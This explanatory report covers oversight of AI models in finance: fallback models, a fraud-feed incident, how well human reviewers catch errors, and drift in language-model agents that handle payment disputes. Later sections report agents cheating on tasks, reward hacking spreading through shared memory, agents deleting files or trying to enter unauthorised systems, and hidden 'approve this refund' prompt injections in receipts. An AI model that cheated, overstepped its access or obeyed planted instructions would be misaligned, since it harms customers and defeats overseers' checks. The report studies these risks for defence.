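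However, a fallback model that nobody has used for two years is an outdated fixed model. Its inputs may no longer exist, or its computers may be unable to handle a million payments a day. The issuer can detect these problems by running the fallback continuously in shadow mode and switching some real traffic to it every few months. Where possible, the fallback should also use different data from the live model, so that one broken feed doesn't disable both.

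Xu and colleagues built smaller fallbacks into their cheque-fraud system. If its fast store of client data fails, the system reads the main database instead, which adds one or two seconds. If a scoring job fails, the system retries it up to three times and then alerts staff. They tested these fallbacks during development by deliberately causing faults. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests that banks should document and test arrangements for suspension, recovery and fallback in their more consequential or autonomous systems.

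Having people take over from a model is a weaker fallback than it seems. If a lender's model decides 2,000 applications a day and a person needs 30 minutes for each, replacing the model would take 125 people working eight hours a day. The remaining staff may not have decided a case alone for years, and would probably be slow and inconsistent. A lender can preserve some of the skill by having staff decide a few cases each month before they see the model's score.

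It is safer to let software switch to the fallback model but require a person to switch back. If software returned to the live model whenever the blocking rate looked normal, the issuer could alternate between the two models all day. The EU regulation similarly requires a person to re-enable trading algorithms that were disabled for repeating themselves too often.

### From alarm to restored service

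Suppose the issuer's account-age feed breaks early on a Monday, just after the nightly update, and starts sending false zeros. The model now blocks about 11,500 payments a day instead of 10,000. The block rate is still far below the hourly limit of 3%, and comparisons between versions don't reveal the fault because every version receives the same zeros.

The analysts who review blocked payments do notice. They normally release 40% of them. If they release 95% of the extra 1,500, the overall share rises to about 47%, above the 46% threshold. It stays there from Monday to Wednesday, and the trigger fires on Wednesday evening. The fraud manager has until noon on Thursday to decide whether to suspend nightly updates, but pauses Wednesday night's update immediately because doing so does little harm.

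On Thursday morning, the team re-examines 100 released payments. In 26 of them the account age is zero, although the customers have held their cards for years. The approved version also blocks too many of this week's payments, so the updates can't be the main cause. The share of payments that seem to come from new accounts has jumped from 4% to 28%, but the account records show that most of those accounts are old, so the team concludes that the data are at fault.

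A rollback would not help yet, because the earlier versions use account age too. At 11 a.m. the manager switches only payments with an account age of zero to the fallback model, which doesn't use that input. Engineers repair the feed at 8 p.m. If the fallback catches 60% of frauds instead of 80%, the nine hours on the fallback add about £14,000 in fraud losses, but more than 500 honest customers avoid a failed payment. Switching every payment to the fallback would have cost more than twice as much.

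The live version has learned from two days of false records, so that evening the manager restores the version from before the fault. The team corrects the stored records from Monday to Thursday and trains a new version on Friday. It then runs the new version in shadow for a week and phones customers whose payments the two versions treat differently. The issuer then releases the new version to 1% of cards for a day, then to 10%, and finally to all of them. The head of validation approves restarting nightly updates about two weeks after the alarm, although the harm to customers stopped within a day.

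The first disputes about payments in the small release arrive weeks later, so the team has to keep comparing the new version with the restored one after the incident seems to be over. The issuer also adds an alarm on every input for a sudden rise in missing or zero values, because an alarm on account age alone would repeat the mistake Knight made after its loss in 2011.

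## How well people catch a model's mistakes

The card issuer's analysts exposed the broken account-age feed because nearly all of the extra blocked payments were obvious mistakes. Many faults are harder to see, and people who check a model's decisions also make mistakes.

### What case review and monitoring can each detect

In the OCC framework, according to Morrison Foerster, human-on-the-loop oversight includes the authority and practical ability to intervene, and not just monitoring. It detects different faults from human-in-the-loop approval:

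| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One case at a time, with its documents | Totals, rates and alarms |
| What the person can detect | Wrong inputs, missing documents, unusual circumstances | Outages, sudden jumps, gradual shifts |
| What the person tends to miss | Slow changes, and errors in cases nobody sent for review | Individual errors that leave the totals unchanged |
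| Main constraint | Time per case | Choice of measures, and delay before acting |

A loan officer who approves each loan may notice that an applicant's payslip contradicts the income on the form, which nobody watching a dashboard would see. But the officer is unlikely to notice that approvals in one region have fallen by a fifth over six months, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself.

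In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation report that lists other forms of oversight. One is contestability, which lets customers appeal against a decision. Customers know things about themselves that reviewers don't, so appeals can reveal errors that case review misses. However, few customers appeal when a loan is wrongly approved, so appeals mostly miss those errors.

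### Why reviewing cases rarely reveals drift

Suppose a fault affects 0.5% of a lender's decisions, and a reviewer examines 100 decisions chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains even one affected case is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

If the reviewer recognises an affected case only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 22%. The sample would need about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case.

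Finding one mistake doesn't reveal a trend, because every model makes some. If a reviewer checks 100 decisions a day and 3% look questionable when nothing is wrong, a fault that raises the rate to 3.5% increases the daily average from 3 to 3.5, which nobody could notice in a day's work. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 7,600 reviewed cases, or 76 days of reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

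The lender can catch many more faulty decisions by reviewing cases where the live model disagrees with the last validated version. Suppose 0.5% of all decisions are faulty, and all of them are among the 2% on which the two versions disagree. A sample of 100 disagreements would then contain about 25 faulty decisions. This works only for faults that the model's updates caused, not for a broken data feed, which affects both versions.

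### Experiments with biased advice

Reviewers may not correct an affected case even when it reaches them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured how well each applicant would do a job by giving them five minutes to solve as many sums as they could. They measured how reliably each applicant would repay a loan by lending them money that tripled in value and letting them decide how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair"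 models left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, and others saw grades from a fair or a generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those who saw a generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Those working without a model favoured women. Those with a fair model showed no such preference, and those with a generic model discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. Fair models did not reduce bias based on nationality.

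But the advice had only a weak effect on each choice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it uncritically.

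This result is awkward for firms that use overrides as evidence of good oversight. These professionals rejected a lot of the model's advice, but the advice still changed which groups they favoured. A manager who looked only at how often they disagreed with the model would have thought they were checking it carefully. Comparing outcomes for men and women would have exposed the problem.

The experiment is only a rough guide to financial review. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant and received the advice before deciding, whereas many reviewers check a decision a model has already made. The generic models also appeared more accurate than the fair ones (91.7% against 84.5% in lending), so a professional who cared only about pay had a reason to follow them.

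*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports much stronger compliance in hiring. One possible reason is that the choices were close. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. When candidates are equally good, following biased advice has little effect on the quality of those chosen. The equivalent cases in lending are applicants near the cut-off, who are also the ones firms most often send to a person.

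In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A score can therefore change how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it.

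Even experts can be misled by bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites Stevenson (2018), which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A firm that tests its reviewers only when it launches a model could easily miss such a change.

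### When people overrule a model that was right

Suppose a model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. Reviewers correct a share $c$ of its mistakes, but also wrongly overrule a share $w$ of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

With $c = 60\%$ and $w = 5\%$, which sounds like a competent reviewer, the results are:

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
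|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 15.5% |

The review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than 7.7% of cases. When a model makes few mistakes, even occasional bad overrides can add more errors than the corrections remove. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, so review can still be worthwhile if it prevents a few very expensive ones. It also supports sending people the cases where the model is least reliable, unless the reviewers are equally unreliable on those cases.

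HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found almost the opposite. Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by staff and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The software's advantage was greatest for risky and complex loans. The experiment did not test people correcting software, but it weakens the assumption that difficult cases always need human judgement.

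Costello, Down and Mehta found a more favourable result in *Machine + Man* (2020). They gave a random group of business lenders a slider for adjusting a model's credit assessment, and those lenders made better decisions overall than lenders without it. People seem most likely to help when they have relevant information that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer may have heard that a company has just lost its largest customer, but one who only rereads the accounts the model used has little to add.

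Loan officers can also influence a model without formally overriding it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined more than 240,000 loan applications at a European bank. Officers could change an applicant's details and run the score again. They did this more often when the first score was just below the approval threshold, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default than their final scores implied. The bank's records would have shown officers complying with the model. If the bank had retrained the model on the changed details, the model would have learned from information that officers had adjusted to get a particular answer. A simple safeguard is to store every attempt and count how many end just above the threshold.

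Tiredness and time pressure probably make review worse, although there is little direct evidence from people overseeing financial AI. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 applications handled by a bank's credit officers. Approvals were lower around midday than early or late in the day. They estimated that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more in one month if officers had decided all day as they did in the early morning. Officers did not receive applications at random times, so some of the difference may reflect the cases themselves. Refusing was the easier choice at that bank, but where accepting a model's recommendation is easier, tiredness might instead lead reviewers to override it less often.

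### Zillow Offers

People can also harm a whole business when they use a model's output to pursue growth. Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It had to forecast what each home would sell for several months later to decide how much to offer.

In its results for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. According to its annual report, the segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

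Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The company's forecasts were too low early in the year, when prices rose faster than expected and made its purchases unusually profitable. They were then too high when growth slowed, after Zillow had bought many more homes. This was a real model error and an example of concept drift.

But a forecasting error did not force Zillow to buy so quickly that it bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold only 3,032. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider described an internal drive, Project Ketchup, to catch up with Zillow's larger rival Opendoor. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had added to the algorithm's prices to win more sellers, and had worsened the backlog by cutting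 payments to renovation contractors. If these allegations are right, managers deliberately overrode the model in a way that increased the risk.

The two causes also made each other worse. With a backlog, the firm owns each home for longer and has to forecast prices further ahead. If monthly price surprises are independent, forecast errors grow with the square root of time, so holding a home for six months instead of three makes the typical error about 40% larger.

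When a company uses a model to set its offers on homes, the model's errors also affect which homes it buys, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. For example, if half of the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, the average error is zero. But if owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the homes the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average. Adding 3% to every offer would raise the average overpayment on those same homes to 5.5%. Testing the model's accuracy on all homes would reveal neither problem.

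Reviewing individual offers would probably not have prevented Zillow's losses, since each offer could look reasonable beside recent sales on the same street. Zillow could have gotten more useful warnings from the number of unsold homes, the share of owners accepting offers, and the gap between actual and forecast resale prices. A hard limit on unsold homes would also have reduced the losses, whether the model or the managers caused them, as long as the managers who wanted growth could not raise the limit by themselves.

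### What makes oversight work better

The Financial Stability Board argues in its consultation report that people need sufficient "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It also recommends that the staff who monitor a model after deployment not be those who built it. Both conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment covered only 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. Such guidance might give a fraud analyst written permission to release a payment without a manager's approval, and to ask the duty manager to suspend the model when several cases show the same fault. Telling staff to use their judgement is not enough if their bonus depends on how quickly they clear cases.

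An analyst with 500 payments to review in an eight-hour day has less than one minute for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the analyst can do 96. The firm then has to hire more people or review fewer cases, because one analyst asked to review all 500 would approve payments without properly checking them. The firm also has to leave time for investigating alarms, and there can easily be more of these than staff can handle.

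Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the model or its data feeds. When the issuer's account-age feed broke, analysts recognised the mistakes only because they could see how long customers had really held their cards. If their screens had used the same feed, they would have seen new accounts with suspicious payments and agreed with the model.

A related safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, though participants liked them less. The task was about nutrition, so the size of the effect in finance is unknown. A lender could require this first judgement for a random sample of cases, since requiring it for all of them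 would take much longer.

Planted test cases address a different problem, which is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching images for objects missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason.

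A card issuer could do the same with invented payments whose correct answer it knows. If it inserted 10 wrongly blocked payments a day for 20 days and analysts caught 140 of the 200, it would estimate that they catch 70% of such mistakes, with a standard error of about three percentage points. It could also measure fatigue by comparing times of day. If analysts caught 80 of 100 planted cases in the morning but only 60 of 100 in the last hours of the day, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. The issuer would have to keep the invented payments out of the training data and vary them so that analysts didn't learn to recognise them.

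Without such a test, override rates are hard to interpret. The issuer's analysts leave at least half of the model's mistakes in place, even though their normal release rate of 40% of the blocked payments they review looks like thorough scrutiny. Only a fifth of blocked payments are frauds, so about 400 in a random sample of 500 would come from honest customers, but the analysts would release only 200 of the 500. The Financial Stability Board proposes investigating both reviewers who almost always approve and patterns of overrides that suggest a model is badly misaligned with its purpose. In either case, the firm still has to find out whether the model's decisions or the reviewers' were correct.

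Recorded reasons help with that. Take a lender that earns £100 on each loan repaid and loses £1,000 on each default. Loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the model would have declined, and record why:

| Reason for override | Loans | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer verified additional income | 50 | 1 | £3,900 |
| Long-standing customer | 50 | 5 | −£500 |
| Total | 100 | 6 | £3,400 |

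The overrides were profitable overall, but those made for the second reason lost money. With so few defaults, the difference could be due to chance, so the lender should collect more results before banning overrides for that reason. The lender also can't use this method to measure overrides that refused applicants the model had approved, because refused applicants leave no repayment data.

Some disagreements have no settled right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers who protect people's rights must judge fairness as well as accuracy, and that the accepted view of fairness may change. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. Planted cases can test whether reviewers notice a false income or a wrong account age, but not whether they balance two definitions of fairness correctly.

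### The dispute over human-in-the-loop

In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubted the value of having a human in the loop as a safeguard. They suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more.

Many firms hold a similar view. At roundtables in late 2025, participants said that agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system could do (Bank of England, 2026). At a February meeting, one member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time as well as its outputs (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In the Bank's June minutes, members suggested wargaming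 (simulating how a system might fail) where human approval was impractical. The participants were not stating Bank policy, and many of them work for banks or technology companies, which would save money if they needed fewer manual approvals.

Approving individual outputs can create false confidence, which is the best argument for focusing on accountability. Reviewers can't see slow drift, may copy the model's bias, and may have only seconds for each case. If something goes wrong, the firm can blame a junior employee who approved a decision but had no power over the system. A senior manager responsible for the whole process has a reason to pay for testing and monitoring, and can assign reviewers to the cases where they help most.

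Ravi Menon, the former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said in a November speech that banks and wealth managers must strictly limit the autonomy of AI agents that manage clients' money, because these agents can decide and trade quickly enough to defeat existing safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He saw no reason to give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager.

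The strongest argument for software-enforced limits is that people are mostly held accountable after the damage is done. Disciplining a manager doesn't recover a client's money once an agent has sent it to a thief. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A software-enforced limit would apply even if nobody recognised the manipulation.

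In practice, these positions differ mainly over which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval. Menon also observed that a family office does not approve every trade its outside manager makes, so his comparison supports firm boundaries rather than approval of every action. The Financial Stability Board lists human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value among the controls that firms use. DIGIT reported that the Board's final report in October recommends supervision proportionate to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy.

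The staff time needed for prior approval depends heavily on which actions require it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 supplier payments a day, of which 50 are above £100,000, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every payment would take 104 people a full day, while checking only the 50 large ones would take one person just over four hours. A cap on the total of smaller payments would stop the agent from getting round the limit by splitting a large payment. Prior approval therefore seems worth the staff time for actions that are large, rare and hard to reverse, while monitoring and automatic limits are better suited to the rest. However, the person approving the 50 payments may see nothing wrong for months, and would need planted test cases as much as the fraud analysts do.

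## Generative models and agents that change without retraining

A card issuer can freeze its fraud model by switching off retraining. It has less control over a language model, because a vendor often runs the model on its own computers and because the output depends on much more than the model. The firm adds written instructions, called a prompt, and usually a collection of documents for the software to search. An agent may also have a memory of earlier cases and tools for taking actions, such as access to a payment system. A change to any of these can alter the system's behaviour without the firm training anything. The OCC notes that the 2026 US model-risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although the OCC's November framework covers them.

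### Changes that involve no training

Suppose the issuer uses an agent to draft decisions on disputed payments. The agent reads the customer's complaint and the payment record, searches the issuer's policies, and recommends a refund, a refusal or a request for more evidence. A staff member reads every draft and makes the decision.

A vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name, or alter the software that runs it. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a fault that the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2025. Its Claude model had produced random anomalies because of an error in the software that picks each next piece of text. The error appeared only when the server processed certain numbers of requests together, so a client could easily have missed it in a few tests.

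Someone at the issuer can also edit the prompt in a minute. A manager who wants fewer complaints might add "give customers the benefit of the doubt on small amounts". The effect of such an edit is hard to predict. When Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on security tasks, the strictest wording cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised it in four models.

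The searched documents change whenever the issuer revises a policy. Even with the same documents, the search software may return passages in a different order, which can change the answer. Khatchadourian and Franco had to keep that order constant to get repeatable results.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some of that work was cheating, meaning that it passed an automated check without properly doing the task. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

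These were not financial tasks, and a 32% cheating rate among agents that had seen no cheats suggests that the set-up made cheating tempting. But the result suggests that if staff reject a bad draft and the agent's memory keeps it, the draft may still influence later ones. Deleting the draft from a shared record may not be enough, since the agents in the experiment cheated even when the record was empty. The issuer would also have to restart any agent that had already read the draft.

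Finally, an agent can gain a tool, which may greatly increase the harm a mistake can do without changing the agent's text. A person usually grants the tool, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also studies agents that expand their own tools and memory, and calls the harmful cases "mis-evolution".

### Telling random variation from lasting change

A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from the most likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely candidate, but its answers can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. When two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model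 picks, and all the text that follows may then differ. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

So if the dispute agent recommends a refund on Monday and a refusal for an identical case on Tuesday, the system may not have changed at all. To find out, the issuer can keep a fixed set of old disputes and run each one several times on the approved system and several times on the current one:

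| Test dispute | Refunds in 10 runs, approved system | Refunds in 10 runs, current system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | No change |
| B | 5 | 6 | Random variation |
| C | 10 | 0 | Lasting change |

If both systems had recommended a refund for dispute C half the time, the chance of ten refunds followed by ten refusals would be about one in a million.

The same idea works for the whole set. Let $p$ be the probability that the approved system recommends a refund in a given case, and $q$ the probability that the current one does. The chance that one run of each gives different answers is

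$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{random variation}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{lasting change}}$$

The random part of the difference is how often each system gives different answers when run twice on the same case, averaged over the two systems. If the old system refunds a case 90% of the time and the new one refunds it 40% of the time, their decisions differ 58% of the time, of which 33 points are random variation and 25 points are lasting change.

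Suppose the issuer has 200 test disputes. The approved system always gives the same answer to 190 of them, and the other 10 are toss-ups. If the issuer ran every case once on each system, it should expect about 5 different answers even if nothing had changed. If a vendor update also permanently reversed the answers to 6 of the 190, it should expect about 11. Ten runs per case, or 2,000 for each system, would make those 6 obvious, whereas a single comparison would not separate them from the toss-ups. Ten runs still give only rough estimates of $p$ and $q$, so for a toss-up that hasn't changed, the estimated lasting part averages 0.05 instead of zero.

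Repeated runs show that something has changed, but not which part of the system caused it. If the issuer runs the tests with saved copies of the prompt, documents and memory, any lasting change must come from the vendor. A second set of runs with the live versions then shows the combined effect. The issuer should discard the tested copy's memory afterwards, or the agent may start to remember the test cases.

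Researchers have tracked language models in similar ways since 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared fixed versions of ChatGPT. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every day or every month with the same questions from 21 sets of language tasks, because the service might change between known versions. A firm that relies on a vendor to announce updates could miss such changes, so it should run its tests on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

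### Consistency in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, measured run-to-run variation on three tasks. Models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, turned plain-language questions into database queries, and wrote client summaries with a compulsory disclaimer. The researchers use "drift" for this variation, although they did not measure change over time. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, 480 runs in all, and recorded how often the output was identical, character for character:

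| Model | Annual reports, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

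Consistency depended a lot on the task. Four of the five models wrote identical database queries every time, probably because a query has a strict format and few sensible wordings. Answers to questions about long documents varied the most.

Sixteen runs leave a wide margin of error. A score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%, and a score of 12.5% (two runs in 16) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. In one test at temperature 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56% when it handled one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with 16. There is no obvious reason why four should be best, so much of that difference may be chance.

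Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit all regulated tasks and that the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, is "non-compliant". The difference between it and the small models is too large to be chance, but one model is weak evidence about large models in general, and all five models tested are more than a year old. The measure is also very strict. Two letters that refuse the same refund in different words count as inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a model that wrongly refuses the same dispute 16 times scores 100%. An auditor can also check what a model did from a stored copy of its answer, even if nobody can reproduce it.

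Some of their remedies are inexpensive. A firm can set the temperature to zero, fix the random seed and the order of retrieved passages, require a set format, and log every prompt and answer. For important decisions, they suggest running the model several times and proceeding only if the answers agree. If the issuer required three matching recommendations, a case where the model was equally likely to give either of two answers would go to a person 75% of the time, compared with 3% for a case where it gave the same answer in 99% of runs. This triples the cost of running the model but identifies cases where the answer depends on chance.

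### How much models from one vendor differ

Agents can differ in how they reach a result as well as in what they write. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

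| Vendor | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

These results show that a firm can't assume two models from one vendor behave alike. The two Gemini 4 models belong to the same generation, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. The margins of error are wide, but the range for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is still well below the score of Claude Opus 5. The results come from test scenarios rather than bank deployments, so they don't predict how often a dispute agent would cheat.

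A new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, although the newer model was better in these examples. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a fraudster could hide the words "approve this refund" in a receipt attached to a dispute. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's scored better on cheating. An issuer that chose a model by its cheating score alone might therefore get one that is easier to manipulate.

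An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A score of 8.0% could mean that an agent cheated occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheated every time in two of the 25 and never in the others. In the second case, the average would be of little use to a firm whose work resembled one of those two. The issuer therefore needs its own scenarios, based on disputes.

### What to monitor when the output is text or an action

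The measures that banks use for scores, such as the PSI, don't apply directly to a letter or a sequence of actions. The issuer could monitor these signals instead:

| Signal | Example of a change | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on fixed test cases | Refunds recommended in 174 of 200 old disputes instead of 160 | New model, prompt or policy |
| Tool calls | Nine searches per dispute instead of three | The agent can't find a policy that someone has moved |
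| Permissions used | First use of access to customers' addresses | New behaviour, or hidden instructions in a document |
| Refusals | The model declines 4% of disputes instead of 0.5% | A new vendor filter mistakes descriptions of fraud for requests to commit it |
| Human corrections | Staff change the decision in 12% of drafts instead of 6% | Worse drafts, or stricter staff |
| Rare harmful events | A draft reveals another customer's details | Any cause; a single case needs investigation |

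Staff should record whether they changed the decision or only the wording. If they reword half the letters, a count of all edits would hide a rise in wrong decisions.

An agent can cause harm through a sequence of actions that each look harmless. For example, looking up a customer's phone number and drafting a letter are both normal, but an agent that puts one customer's number in another customer's letter has leaked it. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent can create vulnerabilities by taking an unexpected action towards the goal it was given, and that these may be hard to spot in real time.

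Another language model can read the full record of each run to catch such sequences. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a monitor like this to look for cheating in its evaluations. It tested the monitor on known examples of cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The issuer could test its own monitor the same way and use the catch rate to correct its counts. If the monitor catches 80% of planted examples and correctly flags 40 real cases in a month, the true number is probably closer to 50.

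Testing can't rule out rare events. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 2,000 clean runs, a harmful action could still occur in 0.15% of disputes, which is nearly one a day for an issuer that handles 600 disputes a day. The real uncertainty is greater because the 2,000 runs reuse the same 200 disputes, so they cover only 200 different situations.

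### A dispute agent that starts to issue refunds

The issuer's validators approve the agent to draft decisions for staff. On the 200 test disputes, it recommends an average of 160 refunds, and the validators accept anything from 152 to 168. The system then changes three times, and the issuer trains nothing:

| Month | Change | Refunds recommended in 200 test disputes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Launch; staff decide every case | 160 | Approved |
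| March | The vendor replaces the model | 161 | Within the approved limits after retesting |
| April | A manager adds the "benefit of the doubt" sentence | 174 | Outside the tested range of behaviour |
| June | The agent may issue refunds of up to £50 without staff | 174 | Outside the approved use |

In April, the tests detect the change. The validators read the extra recommendations, find most of them reasonable, and approve the new range because staff still decide every case. In June, the test results stay the same, but the agent is outside its approved use as soon as the new permission takes effect, even before it issues a refund, because the validators approved it to write drafts and it can now move money.

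At first the harm looks trivial. Suppose 200 of the 600 daily disputes are below £50, averaging £30, and the agent gets 3% of them wrong, which is six mistakes a day. If staff used to catch 60% of these mistakes, two or three a day got through, and now all six do. Even if every mistake were an undeserved refund, the total would be £180 a day, less than the cost of staff checking 200 cases.

But these figures come from a period when staff read every claim. Customers may learn that the issuer pays small claims automatically, and dishonest customers can then submit more of them. Hidden instructions in a receipt, which could previously produce only a bad draft, can now trigger a payment. A fault could also make the agent repeat the same refund, and a limit of £50 per refund would not stop it from paying £50 a thousand times.

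Permissions also tend to grow. If nothing goes wrong by August, a manager may ask to raise the limit to £100, and later to £250. Each request looks modest beside the previous limit, just as each nightly version of the fraud model looked similar to the one before. The issuer should therefore compare each request with the permissions that validators last tested. This is much easier than measuring drift, because software can check the agent's tools, amounts and accounts against the approved list every day, and any difference is an actual change, not statistical noise. Permissions that the agent hasn't used for months can probably be removed.

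### What hard limits, approval and pinning cost

The issuer should enforce hard limits in the payment system rather than in the prompt, because a model may not follow its instructions. For small refunds, the payment system could allow only one refund per payment, send it only to the card used, and stop at a daily total of £9,000, which is 50% above the normal £6,000. If an agent got stuck in a loop and issued a £50 refund every second, the daily cap would stop it after three minutes, instead of letting it pay out £180,000 in an hour.

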